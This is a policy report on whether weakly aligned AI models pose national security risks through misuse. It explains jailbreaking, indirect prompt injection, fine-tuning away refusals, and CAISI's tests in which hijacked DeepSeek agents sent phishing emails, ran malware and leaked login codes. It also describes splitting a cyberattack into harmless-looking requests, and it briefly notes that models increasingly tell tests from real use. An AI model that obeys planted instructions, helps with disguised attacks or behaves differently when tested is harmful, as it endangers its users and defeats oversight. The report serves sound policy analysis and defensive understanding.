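# Does weak alignment of AI models create national security risks through manipulation and misuse?

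## What it means to manipulate a model, and how misuse is meant to be stopped

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, including computer code. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as to write malware or help build a weapon, but the refusals are imperfect. No current system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress.

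Some people think a model that anyone can talk, trick or retrain into helping is a national security risk, because hostile states and criminals can use it to produce propaganda and cyberattacks at scale. Others think misuse depends mainly on how developers release a model, who may use it and how closely that use is monitored.

In this debate, alignment means how far a model's behaviour follows the intentions and values its developer meant it to have. Alignment is weak where the trained values and refusals are missing or give way easily under pressure. Whether being easy to misuse counts as a failure of alignment is contested. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that "harmful" is a value judgement and keep to cases that large parts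 of society would call harmful.

### Where abilities and refusals come from

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights in stages. In the main training run, called pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. A text model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to write, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

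To predict text about chemistry, network administration or speechwriting, a model has to learn a good deal about each subject. This training doesn't teach it to separate acceptable uses of that knowledge from unacceptable ones. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that the resulting base model has broad abilities and no built-in safety rules. Such a model may produce harmful output or fail to follow instructions.

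Models learn to refuse requests afterwards, in post-training. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of good replies, some of which are refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and the developer turns their preferences into a reward that the model is trained to maximise. In newer variants, another AI system does much of the judging, using a written set of principles. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

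Post-training is the lighter stage, though less so than it used to be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as needing a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of human labour. In the development pipeline that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured, reinforcement learning alone took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the computing (not counting the offline generation of training data). For the reasoning models in that pipeline, most of the computing went on practice answers to problems that a computer can check. Developers use this method for mathematics and code, and it trains skill rather than refusals. Post-training now adds a good deal of ability too, so "abilities first, refusals later" is a simplification.

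When a refusal fails, the model still has the underlying ability, mainly because refusal training removes very little of it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities". Studies of models' internals also suggest this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one in which post-training changed how a model represents refusal but left its representation of knowledge in place.

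The best-known account of this weakness is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). It found that models without safety training produced harmful text less often when their replies were made to start with the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot". This means that training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies. The paper also found evidence that training had worked this way in the safety-trained models of the time, because most of the measurable difference between the models before and after safety training lay in those opening words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, limits this finding to the models and attacks studied. The finding does not establish that all aligned models share one shallow structure.

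Deeper training would still leave the difficulty of telling harmless requests from malicious ones, which GAO gives as a basic reason why misuse is possible. A request to find flaws in software reads the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker.

### Who manipulates a model, and with what access

The three main ways to turn a model against its developer's intentions are jailbreaking, agent hijacking and retraining. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the access they require, which separates these three quite clearly.

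A user jailbreaks a model by wording an input so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. This requires only the ability to send requests and read replies. The model itself does not change, so other users get the same refusals as before. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can see the attempt, train against it and close the user's account. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch each weakness and attackers look for the next.

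In agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never use the model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, describes how an attacker plants instructions in material that somebody else's agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The attacker hopes that the agent will leak its user's data or run malicious code, and only needs control over some source that the agent consults. NIST traces the problem to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it has no sure way to tell its user's orders from a sentence on a web page. Refusal training is an awkward defence here because the user is the victim. An instruction to forward a file may be proper when it comes from the user, so a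 model cannot simply learn to refuse it.

Retraining requires control of the weights. Whoever has it can continue the training and undo the refusals, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples have sometimes been enough. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this control. Outsiders normally don't have it over a hosted model, which users reach only through the provider's servers. However, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives them part of the same power under the provider's supervision. Someone could also steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A jailbreak may have to be repeated in every conversation, while a retrained model complies by default. Whoever retrained the model can share it, and the original developer can neither monitor nor recall it.

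### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers use other safeguards besides refusals. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, maps five practices: filtering training data, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list, judging by the summary in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). GovAI mapped these practices with non-state actors in mind. A state has more money, staff and patience, and may have capable models of its own, so a safeguard that stops a lone criminal could still fail against an intelligence service.

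Filtering training data is a safeguard built into the model itself. Before pre-training, developers remove documents on subjects such as weapons development, so that a jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned. But someone can supply the missing knowledge later, in a prompt or through further training, and models sometimes piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This makes it poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks and propaganda, the two kinds of misuse at issue here. A model needs much of the same knowledge to defend a network as to attack one, and it is hard to see which documents a developer could delete to leave a model able to write a persuasive speech but unable to write propaganda.

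Post-training, including the refusal training described above, is also a safeguard built into the model. Developers strengthen it by attacking their own models and training on the failures. Too much of this training can make a model so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions.

Separate programs, often smaller language models, monitor what users send and what the model returns. Some monitors also examine the model's internal activity while it works. When a monitor flags possible misuse, the provider can block the reply, end the session, refer the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contact the police. Stricter monitors catch more misuse but also block more legitimate work, and keeping logs for later analysis means users lose some privacy.

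Access control is another safeguard outside the model, and includes identity checks, different versions for different customers, gradual release, and limits on what an agent can access. Providers can use it to loosen safeguards as well as tighten them, for example by giving verified vaccine researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking customers against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions.

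Evaluation before release is a safeguard around the model only in a looser sense, because a test doesn't itself stop anyone from misusing it. Developers use evaluation to learn what the model can do and how well the other safeguards hold, and so to decide whether to release it, to whom and with what protection. The time for this can be short. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Testing has also become less dependable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

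No single layer of safeguards is reliable, so developers combine several, and how well the combination withstands attack has to be measured. Whether a safeguard is in the model or around it determines who can switch it off. Monitors and identity checks work only where the provider runs the model, because someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

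### When a harm is a matter of national security

Much misuse of AI is ordinary crime, such as fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Harm becomes a matter of national security when it threatens a state's ability to govern and defend itself, or the systems on which a whole population depends. Such harms include espionage, the theft of secrets from governments, armed forces and their suppliers, usually for another state. They also include attacks on infrastructure such as power, water and communications, and covert foreign influence, in which one government tries to sway another country's politics while hiding its role.

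The technique used in an attack seldom determines whether it threatens national security. The same deceptive email can empty a pensioner's bank account or open a defence ministry's network. The threat also depends on who is behind the attack, what they want and how much damage it could do, and these criteria can conflict. A gang that shuts down hospitals for ransom has no political aim, yet it may do more damage than a foreign propaganda account that nobody reads. Bengio and colleagues found both criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively using general-purpose AI, so a count of malicious uses is a poor measure of national security risk until someone sorts the cases.

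AI companies have given far more attention to cyberattacks than to propaganda and manipulation. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The forum's report on safeguards concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act or improve themselves autonomously, and does not include propaganda among the main risks. Of the twelve company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated at the end of 2025, only those of Google, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 listed manipulation or persuasion. A company may still forbid covert propaganda in its terms of use, but that is a weaker commitment than a risk threshold that can delay a model's release.

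### From intent to effect

Several steps separate a model's harmful answer from harm to national security. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor gathers the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm by some route, and others respond. The dispute over weak alignment requires dividing the early steps further, into intent, access, compliance, uplift and effect.

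Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, and no safeguard on a model changes that intent. That person then needs access to a capable enough model, through an account, a download or theft. A hijacker uses the victim's access. Those who see misuse as a matter of deployment focus mostly on access. Next, the model has to comply. Alignment directly affects compliance and little else in the chain, so those who see weak alignment as the danger start with this step.

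A model's compliance matters only so far as it brings uplift, meaning how much more harm an attacker can do with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine, a hired programmer or a rival model. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues link compliance to uplift quantitatively. Their example developer has testers attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to get past them, and feeds the estimate into a quantitative model of uplift. A safeguard that people sometimes break can therefore still be worth having, provided that breaking it takes enough effort to put off most attackers. However, judging each model by the uplift it adds to what already exists can overlook cumulative risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can add up to a large one.

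The last link, effect, depends on much besides AI. Someone who uses a model to design a toxin still has to obtain the ingredients and make it. Malware may target a flaw that the machine's owner has already fixed. An influence campaign needs accounts that look authentic, and Anderljung and Hazell argue that a large campaign will fail if its operators cannot spread their material widely, however much text the model writes.

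## The case that weak alignment is a national security risk

Set out as premises, the argument that weak alignment threatens national security runs like this:

1. AI models are useful for cyberattacks and propaganda.
2. For many models, trained refusals are the main barrier between that usefulness and someone who wants to do harm.
3. The barrier gives way cheaply.
4. Once a way past it works, a machine can repeat it as often as the attacker likes.
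5. Hostile states and criminals want the result.

If all five hold, weak alignment gives hostile states and criminals more attacks and more propaganda than they could otherwise produce.

Someone could accept premises 1, 4 and 5 without any view on alignment. Wagman's *Weaponized AI*, a commentary for Harvard's Ash Center that never mentions refusals, argues that AI has made cyberattacks, misinformation and fraud much easier, and that criminals now use agents to write millions of scams tailored to their victims.

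Alignment enters the argument in premises 2 and 3. They are most plausible for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines, where no provider monitors its use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, connect this to premise 4. People with little skill can reuse one working jailbreak for many requests, and the developer cannot patch copies already in circulation.

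### Who makes the argument

The US Commerce Department has done the most to give the argument official support. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists CAISI's tasks, which include testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and looking for "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems.

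Officials rarely use the word "alignment" in this report's sense, and CAISI writes about security instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan (quoted in Khanna, 2026) told CAISI to study Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", where alignment means agreement with a party line.

When CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September, Lutnick said that DeepSeek's weakness "isn't just technical" and showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's announcement *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which quoted him, stated more cautiously that the models' shortcomings in security and censorship "may pose a risk to application developers, consumers and U.S. national security".

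Members of Congress had reached a stronger conclusion before CAISI's evaluation. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published that April by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security", saying that its app sends data to China, exposes users to security flaws and censors information. The evaluation gave members numbers to cite, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. It also quotes Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, who called the spread of Chinese models "Huawei on steroids", a reference to the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The House committees made the same comparison in November 2026, recalling that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese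 equipment from American networks.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The official version of the argument is founded on the evaluation published on September 30, 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies.

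The jailbreaking result bears most directly on premise 3. CAISI's testers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. According to NIST, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of them, while the US reference models responded to 8%.

CAISI also planted malicious instructions in the material agents were working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on their users' login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one of these tasks, the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. In one set of tests, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of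 attempts and the leading US model wrote none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

To measure political slant, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the US models did, but these appeared in only a small minority of answers. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the US models. The jailbreaking figure, by contrast, covers nearly all the responses in that test.

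Another finding was that the best US model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The finding on ability counts somewhat against premise 1, because a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to a hacker. By CAISI's figures, V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved about 74%. V3.1 was closer to Opus 4, another American model, which solved 47%. An attacker choosing a tool in September 2025 had to weigh DeepSeek's compliance against its weaker hacking ability.

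That trade-off has since become easier for attackers. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger now than when CAISI first published.

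The evidence for premise 3 is more mixed. CAISI's publication on V4 Pro contained no security results, but Struppek and colleagues tested the model and found that it refused every direct harmful request but complied in 98–100% of cases when they used simple attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Zhipu model appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models in the test. The 94% figure is for a 2025 DeepSeek model, so it would be a mistake to apply it to Chinese models in general.

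### Two different claims about Chinese models

The 2025 evaluation combines two separate claims, that anyone can misuse these models and that the models reflect their maker's politics. NIST based a single national security warning on both.

In terms of alignment, the two claims are close to opposites. A jailbroken model is doing what its developer trained it not to do. A model that recites its government's line because its developer trained it to is doing exactly what the developer intended. If that is dangerous, the danger comes from training that worked. (Some of the slant may be accidental, since a model that learns from Chinese text will pick up views common in it.)

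DeepSeek's R1-0528 shows that a developer can tighten political control over a model without making it easier to misuse, though one model can't establish a general pattern. CAISI found R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, and later described the same model as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) likewise reports that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release on political questions up to that point.

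Open weights let anyone retrain a model to drop its refusals, but its politics may be harder to remove. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) describes modified versions of DeepSeek's models whose makers advertised them as "uncensored". It argues that these makers may have been looking for the wrong thing, since Chinese propaganda policy aims to guide public opinion as well as delete unwanted facts. A model can answer every question about Taiwan and still frame each answer as Beijing would. The testing behind the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* supports this, finding that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance. If that holds generally, open weights increase the risk of misuse but do little to reduce the risk of political manipulation.

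The two claims also call for different policies. Political slant and hijacking harm a model's ordinary users, so both do more harm as more people use it. Download counts are a reasonable concern for both, but they hardly matter for deliberate misuse, since a hostile intelligence service needs to download the model only once. LaHood's bill could protect officials from slanted answers and hijacked agents, but it would not stop foreign hackers from using DeepSeek. Washington has mostly used CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as a reason for Americans not to adopt Chinese models, which would not stop others from attacking with them either. Senator Budd (2026), for example, wrote that CAISI's work helps developers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

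In later publications, CAISI has examined the claims separately, though perhaps not by design. In December 2025 it published censorship results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but no test of misuse. The model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 included tests of jailbreaking and hijacking but none of political slant. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee, complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on political slant, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

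Neither claim supplies the evidence missing from premise 1. The narrative test measured what a model tells a user who asks about Chinese politics, and none of the results in NIST's announcement measured how well a model writes propaganda when an operator orders it. The original evidence for the argument is therefore almost entirely about cyberattacks and other crimes.

### Objections to the evidence

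Critics have five main objections to the evaluation. Eric Hartford, who has a stake in the matter because he makes "uncensored" models, raises several of them in an essay.

The first objection is that a model can comply with a malicious request without causing harm. Hartford argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation demonstrated only that the models "respond to prompts in ways we don't like". The 94% figure counts responses, and a response to a malicious request may be vague, wrong or no better than a web search. This objection disputes premise 1, not premise 3, because it denies that the attacker has gained anything.

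CAISI acknowledges that a jailbroken model may respond without giving any useful information, so its tests of GLM-5.2 also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. But Struppek and colleagues found that V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so empty answers can't explain every high score. Both studies show what a model will give an attacker, but neither measures uplift, which would require comparing that with what the attacker could get elsewhere.

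Another objection is that CAISI only simulated the hijacking. Simulation is the responsible way to let an agent run malware and a fair way to compare models, but it can't show how often attackers get planted text in front of a real agent, or what that agent has permission to do. The tests therefore support only a narrower version of premise 3, that the barrier fails if an attack reaches the agent. The hijacking result is also weaker evidence about refusals than the jailbreaking result, since refusal training does little against hijacking.

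A more serious difficulty is that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service. Hartford accuses NIST of blurring three cases: using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China; running the weights at home, which sends data nowhere; and using a copy on another company's servers. This is a strong reply to fears of spying, and Hartford is right that the evaluation reported no backdoors. But it strengthens the case for worrying about misuse, because a hacker who runs the model at home sends no data to anyone, so nobody can notice what the hacker is doing.

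The set-up casts doubt on what the comparison measured, which affects premise 2. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, where CAISI described its method in detail, the US models kept their providers' filters, while the Chinese models ran with no added filters, as they would on a user's own machine. CAISI warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. If the 2025 comparison used the same method, some of the gap between 94% and 8% came from safeguards around the models rather than better refusal training. People who think misuse depends on deployment could cite the same figures as support. The political results don't have this problem, because with no outside filter in place, the slant must have come from the model itself.

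Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. This is partly mistaken, because CAISI included gpt-oss, which is open-weight. But DeepSeek's models were not the only ones with weak refusals. In an early 2025 Cisco test reported by SecurityWeek, attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models that Cisco compared with DeepSeek's.

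The last objection is that the announcement served a trade rivalry. Hartford calls the evaluation industrial policy, and Chinese critics say much the same of American warnings in general. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, covering jailbreaks and hijacking. In Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the center's report, the editors reply in their introduction that talk of such threats is a way to lobby the US government to hold China down.

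There is plenty of evidence for the motive. CAISI's mandate includes ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards". In his letter *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), Cotton warned of possible backdoors in Chinese models and also asked for a strategy to win foreign customers for American ones. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluators were more modest. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes their statement that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and are not a claim that any model is superior.

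Although a motive doesn't make any of the five premises false, it is a reason to check the choice of models and benchmarks. The private benchmarks make that hard for outsiders, so the best check is an independent test. In one such test, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found DeepSeek's next generation of models about as easy to jailbreak as CAISI had found the last. CAISI has also published results that don't help sell American AI. By May 2026 its figures showed DeepSeek V4 Pro costing less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed one of the findings Lutnick had celebrated.

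## The case that misuse is a matter of deployment and access

People who see misuse as a matter of deployment dispute the second premise of that argument, that trained refusals are the main barrier to using a capable model for harm. They think refusals would be a poor main barrier even if nobody could break them. In the best-known version of this view, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

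### What a request leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might warn of an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives. They argue that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. They don't deny that models are useful to criminals. In their own small tests, models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people.

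Propaganda has the same problem. Even if a developer trained a model that refused every request to write something false, a propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to spread vaccine hesitancy. A test that counts a model's false statements would not detect this use.

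None of this requires a jailbreak, and a model that refused all of CAISI's overtly malicious requests would still write the email. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks may be fixable, but call the model's lack of context the more fundamental problem.

Basic probability explains why training can't solve this. The odds that a request is malicious, after reading it, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of an attacker's probability of sending those words to an honest user's. If both are equally likely to send them, that ratio is 1 and reading the request doesn't change the odds. If one in 10,000 requests for a businesslike email with a link comes from a criminal, a model that refuses them all turns away 9,999 honest requests for each criminal one, and a model that grants them all helps every criminal who asks.

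An attacker can also divide a project into parts that each look harmless. Someone trying to break into a regional water company might ask a model to summarise the company's public reports and list its suppliers, as a salesperson would. They might then ask for a polite email saying that a supplier has moved its invoices to a new website, and for a simple login page. Later they might ask for help reading a list of the devices on a network, and finally have the model translate and sort a few thousand documents. These are all ordinary office or IT tasks, and the attacker doesn't mention that the login page steals passwords, that the network belongs to somebody else or that the documents are stolen. A careful attacker would also use separate conversations, or give some of the work to another developer's model, so that no model received the whole set of requests.

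Agents weaken this argument somewhat. In 2024, people mostly used models as chatbots, asking one question at a time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* described models that could work on their own for hours or even days. An agent that breaks into a network, copies the files and sorts them has far more evidence of how it is being used than a chatbot asked for one email.

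Even so, a model may lack the most important fact, which is whether the user has permission. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and a tester with the owner's permission may take exactly the same steps as a criminal. An attacker can also claim to have permission, and a model can't check with the owner. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as a case that a model could handle alone. They withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model lacks information about whether the subject consented.

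They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply by Cullen O'Keefe, objects to blanket statements in either direction and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since the original essay also says that aligning models is worth doing. In its most defensible form, the deployment view accepts refusals where the request itself reveals the harm and looks for other defences where it doesn't, as with much of the work that goes into cyberattacks and propaganda.

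### What a provider can do that a model cannot

The company that runs a hosted model has information that the model doesn't, including which account sent a request, who pays for that account and what other requests came from it. The company can also act on this information. Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it.

Providers can judge an account by its whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than building safety into the model, because an account may have made hundreds of requests, and an analyst can take as long as the case needs. The analyst can also work backwards from a real attack. If a propaganda campaign on social media used text the model wrote, the campaign is evidence of what the user intended.

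To continue the earlier arithmetic, suppose a provider notices three things about an account, each ten times as common among attackers as among honest users: it shares a payment card with a banned account, it has asked for login pages in the style of several unrelated companies, and it has asked about networks whose owners later reported break-ins. If the three clues are independent, odds of one in 10,000 become odds of one in ten. That wouldn't convict anyone, but it's ample reason for a person to look at the account. (Real clues tend to overlap, so the true gain would be smaller.)

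Linking accounts also helps against an attacker who splits a project among several accounts, though not against one who splits it among several companies. Limits on volume address the fear that a machine can repeat an attack endlessly. The provider can count requests, while a model answering one request for an email has no information about whether it is the first that day or the ten-thousandth. Providers can also ban users, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some attackers.

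Identity checks also let a provider loosen its safeguards for some customers. A model that won't write working attack code can't help an engineer who needs that code to test a security fix, but a provider that has verified who the engineer is can offer them a more permissive version.

Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that when the essay came out, there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. They proposed that anyone who hosts a model, whether its weights are open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

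### Choosing who gets the strongest models

In April 2026, two American developers restricted access to models with advanced hacking abilities within a week of each other. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but offered it only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The software developer Simon Willison, who supported the restriction, wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the partners include Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and that they would use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products.

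Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was so good at finding flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. This is a reason to choose users carefully even if the model is good at refusing harmful requests, because software owners and attackers can use the same words to ask it to find flaws.

WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, quotes Anthropic as saying that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy models of that class at scale. The wider release came two months later, on June 9, with two models, according to mythos.one, an unofficial reference site. Fable 5, for the public, passes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for trusted partners, lifts those safeguards in some domains. New versions followed in September, and mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports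 that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards.

Fable and Mythos are an unusually clear example of the deployment view in practice, because a single model carries different risks depending on who may use which version. But Fable, the public version, still needs something to decide which requests are high-risk, and whatever does so has to interpret the same ambiguous words. Having two versions makes mistakes less harmful, because a genuine defender whom Fable turns away can apply for Mythos.

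OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. On April 14 it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying the users who get the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains the approach in terms very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. It says that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the signs that the user is trustworthy and the level of access.

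The programme has several tiers. Customers who pass the first checks get versions of the existing models that are less likely to block legitimate security work. Those who also authenticate themselves as defenders can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. It can also examine compiled software for malware and vulnerabilities without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Within a month, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its successor.

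GPT-5.4-Cyber suggests that a model's danger depends on who can use it as well as how often it refuses. OpenAI deliberately made it more compliant than the standard GPT-5.4, so a test of compliance alone would rank it as the more dangerous of the two. That ranking would be right if someone stole its weights, but it may well be wrong when only a few hundred vetted users have access. OpenAI still relies on refusals and other safeguards for its general release. It began safety training specific to cyberattacks with GPT-5.2 and added further safeguards in later models.

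### The voluntary US testing framework

The US government was already testing models before release through voluntary agreements between CAISI and the major developers. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a further assessment process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's.

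The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select them. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is another measure aimed at the user instead of the model.

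The classified tests measure what a model can do for an attacker, and the order contains nothing about refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended much the same two years earlier. They argued that asking whether a model can be misused is pointless because the answer is always yes, and that testers should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also wanted outsiders to run the tests, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability it can't remove has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, which gives it a reason not to look. Government testing partly meets this recommendation, but a developer that would rather not know can decline to take part.

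An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies worried about product delays and about losing the freedom to share models with allied countries that run their own tests. It adds that others attributed the opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

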